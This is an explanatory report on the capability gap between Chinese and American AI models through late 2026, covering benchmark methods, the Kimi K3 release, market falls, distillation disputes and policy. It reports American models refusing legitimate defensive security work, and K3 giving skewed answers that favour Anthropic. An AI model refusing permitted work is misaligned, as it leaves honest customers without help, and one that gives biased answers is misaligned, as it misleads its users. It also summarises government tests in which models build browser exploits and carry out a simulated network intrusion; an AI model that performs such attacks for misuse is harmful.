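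| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
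| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **Ability score** | | **1,260** | **999** | **800** |

V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task should be about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If those errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

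Yet apart from the perfect score in mathematics, no row of the table shows a difference in odds anywhere near fourteenfold. On PortBench the odds are about 3.5 for GPT-5.5 and 0.8 for V4, a ratio of 4.5. Averaging explains part of this. On a test with one easy, one middling and one very hard task, GPT-5.5's chances might be 99.9%, 93% and 7%. With odds 14 times lower, V4's chances would be 99%, 50% and 0.5%. The average scores would be 67% and 50%, and the odds calculated from those averages differ only twofold. So the factor of 14 applies to the odds on a single task and doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 solves 14 times as many tasks. Averaging probably can't explain the FrontierScience result, though, where V4 came within five points of GPT-5.5 and beat Opus 4.6, which is hard to fit with a single ability score.

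### From points to months

V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fit a straight line for each country through the models that beat every earlier model from the same country. The American line was about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

Estimates of the lag can differ by method because scores rise in jumps as companies release models, and a Chinese model rarely matches an older American model's score exactly. As scaling01 explains, an analyst can use the American model that scored just below the Chinese one, which exaggerates the lag, use the one just above, which understates it, or compare trend lines. For Kimi K3 on Epoch's index, the neighbouring models gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and the trend lines gave 6.1 months. Trend lines depend less on any single release, but they can hide a real change of pace.

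Epoch AI calculates the gap for each day by taking the best Chinese score so far and finding the last date when the leading American model scored no higher. It counts scores within one point as equal. The longest gap, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

In a similar calculation, Epoch AI (2026) found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This is close to a comparison of the two countries, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier is closed. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated its index many times on random resamplings of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This rule is generous, and the less certain a model's score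 is, the more easily the model counts as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap grew from four months to six.

A third method divides the gap in points by the frontier's rate of improvement. The open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. The same index can therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the method, even when the test scores are agreed.

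All these figures look backwards, to when the leader was where the follower is now. Governments often want to know when the follower will reach the leader's present level. If both advance steadily,

backward gap = difference in points / leader's speed

forward gap = difference in points / follower's speed

Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 14 points a year, while the follower gains 12 (an invented figure). The leader had the follower's current score about seven months ago (the backward gap), and the follower will reach the leader's current score in eight months (the forward gap). The forward gap is a forecast, and it can be much longer than the backward gap when the leader has just made a jump. For example, scaling01 projected a forward gap of eleven months for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about twice the backward gap for Kimi K3.

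### Different tests, different gaps

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the DeepSeek models on almost every performance test. Its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI's first reports on Chinese models did not express the gap in months.

That December, CAISI (2025) described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%, and was half a point behind it on a broad test of knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Someone could have reported either that Moonshot had caught up or that it was far behind, depending on which test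 they chose.

Even CAISI's summary of K2 Thinking is open to argument. The model did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but on a second hacking test the score rose from 36.7% to 50.5%, which is a large gain to describe as modest. On Epoch's index, K2 Thinking was about level with a model Alibaba had released in July, but CAISI's table of capability scores included no Alibaba model.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) shows the effect of task length most clearly. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. UK AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated attack with 32 steps, each leading to the next. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Anthropic's Opus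 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the long attack, it did worse than a model released seven months before it that wasn't at the frontier even then.

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, they score almost the same on a test of single steps. Over 100 steps in a row, the first finishes about 37% of its attempts and the second about 5%. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the models it tested stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. It also treated the long attacks as weaker evidence, since it had fewer of them.

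Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested another explanation in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026): open models can look strong but sometimes lack the best closed models' ability to generalise. That would hurt them most on long and unfamiliar tasks. This explanation is plausible, though Clark has a commercial interest in it because Anthropic sells closed models.

The table lists the main estimates for 2026. For CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the lag in months is based on the release dates of the American models that GLM-5.2 matched. The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings.

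| Evaluator and date | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models, all subjects | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2, long simulated attack | Almost 7 |
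| Epoch AI, September | Open models, judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

Whether the gap is closing also depends on the ability being measured. For hacking, UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months was down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. For general ability, Epoch found a slightly wider gap in 2026 than the three-month average for earlier years. UK AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch's October figure suggests that they had not done so by then, although the two organizations use different tests.

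### Is CAISI's eight months too long?

DeepSeek's own results implied a much smaller gap. Based on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, CAISI said V4 appeared about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of benchmarks could explain the difference without any misreporting. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, but DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to publish and did not include some that CAISI used.

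The eight-month gap depends heavily on three of the nine tests. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, V4 averaged 41%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6. On the other six, V4 was slightly ahead, 88% to 87%. Anyone who distrusts those three tests has little reason to think V4 was well behind Opus 4.6.

CAISI built two of the three tests, and outsiders cannot run PortBench because its tasks are private. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggested that DeepSeek may have tuned V4 for public tests, so that it does worse on unfamiliar ones, or that the American government may simply have found that American models win on tests only it can run. The commenter counted CTF-Archive-Diamond among the private tests, but CAISI describes it as public.

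CAISI also has an interest in how far Chinese models are found to trail, because its duties include helping to secure American leadership in AI. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

The main reply is that keeping tests private stops developers from training models on the questions. When a model is trained on a published benchmark, either deliberately or because the developer collected web pages that contain the answers, its score exaggerates what it can do elsewhere. Epoch, which doesn't work for the government, likewise found evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and warned that its own index may understate the gap for this reason. CAISI also committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. The third test, ARC-AGI-2,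 belongs to an independent foundation, and V4 trailed by about as much on it as on PortBench.

CAISI has published results unfavorable to American companies. It found that V4 was cheaper to use than the closest American model on most tests. Two months after reporting the eight-month gap, it put GLM-5.2 only about six months behind overall. An evaluator trying to make Chinese models look weak probably wouldn't have published either finding.

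Choosing tests in advance prevents CAISI from selecting them to fit the results, but it can't make the choice neutral, because an evaluator may already know which kinds of task suit which companies. Private tests can also leak to some developers and not others. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through cloud services, so American developers may have been able to see the questions, though there is no sign that any did. An outside group could best check the results by building its own private tests of long programming and hacking tasks and running the same models on them.

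Test settings also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. UK AISI made no special effort to improve open models' performance and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly.

### The gap grows between releases

Even with a perfect test, the measured gap depends on when it is measured. Suppose a follower releases a new model every four months, and each one matches the frontier of six months earlier. The gap is six months on release day. It then grows by one month every month as the leader keeps improving, reaching ten months just before the follower's next release brings it back to six.

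average gap = gap on release day + half the time between releases = 6 + 4/2 = 8

News coverage concentrates on release day, when the gap is smallest. A reader who remembers an average gap of eight months and then sees a headline about six may conclude that the follower has gained two months, although nothing has changed. Conversely, an analyst who measures the gap a week before a release will find almost ten months and may report that the follower is falling further behind.

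More frequent releases also shorten the average gap. If this follower released a model every two months, still matching the frontier of six months earlier, the average gap would fall from eight months to seven. The gap varies less for China as a whole than for any one company, because its developers release models at different times. In April 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on the 7th, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on the 20th, and V4 Pro also came out that month.

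Timing also makes CAISI's and Epoch's estimates harder to reconcile. CAISI's eight months comes from comparing V4, then newly released, with GPT-5, while Epoch's four months is an average over every day from January to May, including the waits between releases. Counting only release days would lower Epoch's figure and widen the disagreement.

### What a figure in months leaves out

AI models now improve more in a month than they used to. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, so a seven-month lag now amounts to nearly twice as many points as before. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "the months are denser now", making the same point about Kimi K3's smaller lag.

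UK AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks, in hours of expert work, that the best models complete 80% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. An eight-month lag at the slower rate means the leader can handle tasks twice as long, while a lag of five and a half months at the faster rate means tasks about 2.25 times as long. On those figures, the leader's advantage grew even though the lag shrank. But the February estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so much of the change in the doubling time may be a correction to the earlier estimate. If the faster rate applied all along, the advantage fell from about 3.3 times to 2.25.

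A backward gap also doesn't measure how far ahead the leader is. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the difference in ability widened, but the number of months by which Chinese models trailed stayed the same, because that number depends only on when American models passed the Chinese level. CAISI later measured scores of 80% for Mythos Preview and 42% for GLM-5.2 on PortBench.

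CAISI could test Mythos Preview although the public couldn't use it. Most evaluators have to leave such models out, which Epoch gives as a second reason its estimate may be too low. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from internal use would lengthen the American lead, but a fair comparison would also need the dates when internal use of Chinese models began, which outsiders rarely have.

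The gap is far larger in computing capacity than in test scores. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. By August 2026 it had the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly four times as much as in March, at a cost of $6.4 billion. The largest data centre in the world had reached that size two years earlier. Epoch AI found that the largest data centre's capacity had since doubled every seven months, which implies nearly 1.2 million H100s by November 2026, and Horinger has about 7% of that.

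One site is weak evidence of a country's total computing power, and Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips and rent computing power abroad. But the supply of Chinese-made chips also suggests a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total advantage of roughly 200 to one in computing power. Epoch expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 to one by 2028 while Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to nine to one, which would leave a total advantage of about 100 to one. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite this shortage.

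A trailing model can be cheaper to use, depending on what it is compared with. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model of similar ability. V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and across the seven it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI compared V4 with Opus 4.5, an older flagship that it matched on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Opus cost $12.50. Both comparisons are fair. The first is relevant to a business choosing a model today, while the second helps show how quickly last year's best abilities become affordable.

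Defenders also can't tell from a lag what a model can already do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

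## Kimi K3 and its aftermath, July to December 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. That same month, CAISI estimated that another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, was about six months behind the American frontier. Within about a week of Kimi K3's release, Axios declared the American lead gone, the Treasury secretary threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, and David Sacks, who still advised the White House from outside, called for an end to the "Kimi Panic".

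K3 embarrassed some people who had expected Chinese developers to fall further behind. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that a week before the release, the consultancy SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers were too short of computing power to truly reach the frontier. Fortune reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027. K3 fell short of Fable 5, so it refuted neither forecast, but it came close enough to make both look complacent.

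### The model and its price

K3 reads images as well as text and can take in a million tokens at once. Like DeepSeek's V3, it is a mixture of experts, and it uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token:

2.8 trillion parameters × 16/896 = 50 billion

K3 is more than four times as large as V3 but needs only about a third more computing power per token. Moonshot claimed, in a post quoted by SemiAnalysis, that K3's design was about 2.5 times as efficient as that of its predecessor, K2, which would let Moonshot reach the same ability with about 40% of the computing power.

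Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as promised. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives their size as 1.56 terabytes. Running the model requires holding all of them in memory, which alone takes 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes each. Anyone may download K3, but most people who want to use it will have to pay a company that can run it.

Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The output price was less than a third of Fable's, but DeepSeek's R1 had cost less than a twenty-seventh as much as o1-preview. Moonshot's monthly subscriptions ran from $19 to $199, about the same as those for Claude and ChatGPT. K3 also tends to use many tokens. Mowshowitz noted that on a long version of a New York Times word puzzle, it came third among the models tested and cost more to run than Fable. Talk of a second DeepSeek shock was therefore based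 much more on K3's ability than on its price.

Moonshot's results were easy to misread. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The 19 wins might lead a reader to conclude that K3 was better than Sol, although Moonshot had said K3 trailed Sol overall. Counting wins ignores their size, so a model can win most tests by one point and lose the rest by twenty. Moonshot also chose the tests and ran K3 at its maximum effort setting.

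### A sell-off that began in June

Some early reports blamed K3 for a fall in share prices that it did not cause. ChinaTechNews' *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) stated on 17 July that South Korean and Taiwanese shares had closed more than 6% lower on the news. This was true of Taiwan, but the South Korean market was closed that day for Constitution Day. Financial News' *Constitution Day Saved the KOSPI* (2026) describes investors joking online that the holiday had spared them a shock.

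The 6% fall in Seoul had come a day earlier. *KOSPI Closes Down Over 6% Despite 3.7 Trillion Won in Buying* (Kim, 2026) attributed it to weak American chip shares and delays in building data centres, and did not mention K3. Korean investors could not trade in response to the release until 20 July, when the KOSPI fell 4.5%. *KOSPI Closes Down Over 4%, Barely Holding Above 6,500* (Shin, 2026) named K3 as a cause, alongside losses in American chip shares and fighting in the Middle East.

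The table combines these reports with two from the Associated Press, *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (Choe, 2026) and a later one in Newsday.

| Date | Market | Fall | Causes reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Seoul | 6.4% | American chip shares, data centre delays |
| 17 July | Taipei | 6.5% | Worldwide selling of chip shares, K3 |
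| 17 July | Tokyo | 4% | Worldwide selling of chip shares, K3 |
| 17 July | Shanghai | 3% | Worldwide selling of chip shares, K3 |
| 20 July | Seoul | 4.5% | American chip shares, K3, the Middle East |
| 28 July | Seoul | 10.8% | Progress in Chinese chipmaking equipment |

The largest fall followed a different Chinese advance. Jing Jie Yu, a Morningstar analyst, thought investors were frightened by China's progress in making chipmaking machines. That same day, before any rebound could have influenced him, he called the selling "largely a knee-jerk reaction and overdone".

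American chip shares had been falling for weeks when K3 appeared. *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades*, by Reuters' Cherian, Ahmed and Krauskopf, reports that the Philadelphia index of chip companies lost about 10% in the week of the release, its worst week in more than a year, and ended just over 20% below its June record. Those figures imply the index was already about 11% below the record when the week began. On Friday, the day after the release, it fell only 1.6%.

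Even the 4.4% drop in Google's shares on release day is poor evidence of K3's effect, because Bloomberg reported that same Thursday that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. That would have been bad news for Google even without Chinese competition.

Borrowed money made the falls worse. An investor who buys $100 of shares with $50 of borrowed money loses 40% of their own money when the shares fall by 20%. The lender may then demand more collateral, which forces the investor to sell and pushes the price down further. The hedge fund Situational Awareness had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares in this way (Vlastelica, 2026, *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*).

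The Philadelphia index fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008. But Nvidia and Broadcom, which make chips for AI, ended the month higher. If investors had mainly feared that cheap models would reduce demand for AI chips, Nvidia should have been among the biggest losers, as it had been in January 2025. The biggest losers included Intel, which fell 35%, and the memory maker Sandisk, which lost nearly half its value after rising 858% in six months. K3 needs a lot of memory, so it was an odd reason to sell memory makers in particular.

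Investors still had reason to worry about spending. If customers can get a nearly equal model for less, American developers may earn too little to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of new data centres. Amazon and Microsoft partly addressed this concern at the end of July by reaffirming their spending plans. Chip shares then recovered some of their losses, and one fund that holds them gained 14% in four trading days (White, 2026, *Semiconductor Stocks Rebound to Lead Stock Recovery*). K3 probably contributed to the falls of 17 and 20 July, but a sell-off with other causes was already under way.

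### Weeks or months behind?

On the day of the release, Axios wrote that China "appears to be rapidly erasing" the American lead. The next day, it wrote that China had erased it. Few people had been able to use K3 in between because Moonshot's servers were overloaded. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned in 2018 about the dangers of describing AI as a race, replied "No it didn't", though he found K3 undoubtedly impressive.

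Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute made the claim more carefully. He wrote on 18 July that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six- to eight-month lag, and that the gap was now "approaching a matter of weeks" (Shen 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Mowshowitz collected several other estimates from people who tried the model or reasoned from its design.

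| Who | Estimate of K3's position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | The American lead is gone | Two Arena rankings, and a price 40% below Opus 4.8's |
| Fedasiuk | Weeks behind | K3's overall performance; Shen cites a ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI | Level with the best public models of early 2026 | His own coding sessions |
| Mowshowitz | At least four months behind, probably six | A preliminary score on Epoch AI's index, other benchmarks, users' reports |
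| Ryan Greenblatt, AI researcher | About eight months behind | The estimated quality of K3's first, largest stage of training |

Much of the disagreement is about whether K3 was better than Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best public model until Fable 5 arrived in June. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and below only Fable 5 and Sol. If that ranking is right, Anthropic's public models had been ahead of K3 for less than seven weeks, so "weeks" is a fair description. On Epoch AI's index, however, K3 scored between the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which put it about six months behind.

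Two problems with the benchmark comparisons give reason to trust the longer estimate. Ethan Mollick, who had also commented on R1, complained that people were drawing quick conclusions from benchmarks on which many models already scored near the top. Such tests barely distinguish a very good model from a slightly better one, so a trailing model looks closer to the leader than it is. Moonshot also ran K3 at maximum effort, which made the gap look smaller when rivals ran at lower settings.

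Anthropic's Mythos Preview also casts doubt on Fedasiuk's figure. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and Mowshowitz judged K3 to be solidly behind it, which makes the gap more than three months. But the public could not use Mythos, so a comparison of only what customers can buy may fairly leave it out.

Mowshowitz's estimate had weaknesses too. The Epoch score was preliminary and unofficial, and he said he was less certain than usual because so few people had tried the model. K3 was on the Chinese trend line, which was a reason not to be surprised by it, and Mollick also found it roughly where he would have expected. He predicted that people would treat it as another DeepSeek moment anyway.

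K3's size explains some of its improvement over K2. Mowshowitz thought K3 was not clearly better than one should expect of a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and he doubted that the company could soon increase model size that much again. An analyst who extrapolated from K2 and K3 would therefore probably expect too much of the next release.

Alibaba released a strong model within days of K3, which strengthened the impression that China was catching up. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which disclosed that Alibaba owns it. Fedasiuk was by then less definite, telling the newspaper, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

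### What the government test measured

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of K3 on 23 July, a week after its release and four days before the weights were available to download. The test covered only hacking. The evaluators gave the model 41 recent faults in V8, the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser, and asked it to turn each one into a working attack. The benchmark, ExploitBench, gives credit for partial progress, from crashing the browser up to taking control of what it executes.

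K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. It never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, in which attackers can run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 faults. K3's zero does not prove that it cannot do this, since a model with a 7% chance of success on every fault would fail all 41 about one time in 20. But the difference from the American models is far too large to be chance.

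The simulated attack on a corporate network had 32 steps. UK AISI and CAISI reported these results:

| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Best American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 |

K3 succeeded once in ten tries, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, the failed attempts might alert someone, but the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also had a route to the target deliberately built in. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone pointed it at them and gave it a way in.

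The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting anything in the test. K3 may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger model that refuses to help.

An early opinion piece, summarised by OODA Loop, had described K3 as a good model below the frontier that probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities. The test supported the first judgement but only partly supported the second.

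The test also does not show how far K3 trailed in general. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the evaluators could run only a few tests, and they calculated K3's overall hacking score from ExploitBench alone. K3 may also have been unusually weak at hacking. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz suggested that Chinese developers learn less about hacking from American models because those models refuse to help with it. If that is right, the gap in hacking was wider than the gap in science or ordinary programming, and anyone who cited the test as proof of a large American lead in everything made the opposite mistake to Axios's.

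### How much did Moonshot copy?

The Trump administration attributed K3 partly to theft. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated platform to copy Fable while evading detection, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026).

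Users had found signs of copying for themselves. One reported that K3 identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about one time in ten. This is weak evidence, since a model can learn to call itself Claude from chatbot conversations posted on the web. The researcher Jan Betley found a quirk in K3 that is harder to explain that way. Like Claude, K3 rates an AI crash as less likely when the question involves investing in Anthropic.

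OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious about his own company's models. He thought it was too early to tell whether the latest Chinese models had learned from them, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Even if Moonshot did copy Fable, that can explain only part of K3's performance. Fable had been public only since June, so K3 could have learned from it only late in development. The researcher Gavin Leech guessed that distillation from Claude accounted for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains, and training aimed at the benchmarks for 25%. Mowshowitz, Ball and Fedasiuk also thought distillation fell well short of a full explanation. Fedasiuk expected that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

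The accusation also had a practical problem, because anyone who can read a model's answers, including a paying customer, can train another model on them. American developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Kratsios therefore defended ordinary distillation and condemned only covert distillation on an industrial scale. Fedasiuk agreed that the government should punish fraud, such as the use of fake accounts, and not restrict the technique itself.

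### The ban that did not come

Sacks made the first prominent policy argument based on K3's results. On 17 July he called them "concerning" and warned that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) presented his remarks as a reply to Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

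K3 could not be evidence that such a rule had made America lose its lead, because Anthropic's proposal was not law and Moonshot had started developing K3 long before the proposal. Sacks was predicting that requiring approval would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. That prediction can't be judged without knowing how long approval would take, since a two-week test would matter little to a company with a six-month lead.

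Sacks also blamed the safeguards American companies had already built into their models, complaining that "woke lobotomized models" made the country less competitive (Fortune, 2026). He passed on reports that K3 had done defensive security work that Fable and Sol refused. His criticism is fair for tasks that K3 performs equally well, because refusing those gives the public little protection and annoys honest customers. But it doesn't apply to the attacks that K3 failed and the best American models completed. Developers would like to refuse only those attacks, but they have not found a reliable way to separate them from legitimate work.

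Meanwhile, other officials wanted to restrict Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that K3 had revived plans from the previous year. Officials had considered these measures in 2025:

- adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off American access without a licence
- a security warning to discourage companies from using Chinese models
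- an executive order making American companies that host such models liable for security breaches
- rules under the Commerce Department's powers to protect supply chains

Opponents of regulation inside the administration had stopped all four plans. Some of those opponents had since left, and the stronger Chinese models gave the plans' supporters a better argument. K3 therefore revived plans that already existed, much as R1 had helped people who already wanted tighter chip controls.

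Bessent made the threat public on 21 July, when he put sanctions and Entity List designations "on the table" for companies that stole American technology through distillation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, by contrast, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. TechCentral.ie reported that 179 start-ups wrote to the administration that losing access would be a "tax on intelligence". Sacks, who had been alarmed on 17 July, now said "The Kimi Panic needs to stop".

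His two statements are compatible, because a rival's model can be worrying without justifying a ban. But he stressed the Chinese threat when it was an argument against American safety rules and played it down when it was an argument against open models. Huang also had a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model.

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that administration officials had discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, it said, they turned to making American models more competitive. By early August none of the threatened measures had taken effect, and Kimi K3's weights were already public. The White House's new AI framework relied on voluntary cooperation and did not cover open models. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios'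 *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3".

Moonshot had also ignored the government's existing voluntary programme, under which developers submit models for review 30 days before release, and Ball remarked that it really was voluntary.

As a less drastic option, Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed testing every model for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and making access to the American market depend on the result. This would treat Moonshot and OpenAI alike, and it would make sense whether the gap was six weeks or eight months. It could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, but it could affect the companies that run K3 for paying customers, which probably account for most of the model's use because it needs so much hardware.

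The quarrel also discouraged Ball, a well-informed participant. When he defended his post on K3 against Sacks's criticism, Emil Michael, a senior defence official, called him a "supreme idiot". Ball later wrote that hostility to his analysis as an OpenAI employee had made it effectively impossible to keep posting as he used to.

### China in the debate over slowing down

When K3 appeared, American chief executives were already arguing that they could not slow down because China might catch up. This argument assumes that if American developers paused, Chinese developers would keep going and then overtake them. K3 is relevant mainly to the assumption about overtaking, because it affects estimates of how long that would take.

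Even there, the size of the gap is not enough. A follower that learns from the leader may slow down when the leader does:

lead after a pause = lead before − length of the pause × share of its pace the follower keeps

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and pauses for six months. If the follower continues at full speed, it catches up. If it slows to half its pace because it has no new American models to learn from, the leader is still three months ahead. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much of the follower's pace depends on American models. In the distillation dispute, the more someone attributes K3 to copying rather than to Moonshot's engineers, the more they should expect an American pause to slow Moonshot too.

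Mowshowitz guessed that China was deliberately following the American frontier while emphasizing efficiency and wide use. He thought switching from following to leading would be difficult and expensive, and would take a while even if America paused completely. The shortage of computing power supports this view. However, he had no inside information, and outsiders can't easily judge Chinese developers' unreleased work.

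OpenAI tested the argument on a small scale in August, when it stopped part of its training for two weeks. Two weeks is about a thirteenth of a six-month lead, or a third of a six-week lead.

By September the debate had turned to whether companies could slow down together. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could discuss safety. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Companies could therefore cite fear of a lawsuit as well as fear of China as a reason not to pause, though only the fear of China depended on how good K3 was.

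On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord also covers AI that does not surpass people, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six American companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The government kept safety measures even though a Chinese rival was close, but it did not order a slowdown.

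The two governments also began to discuss the assumption that China would never hold back. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

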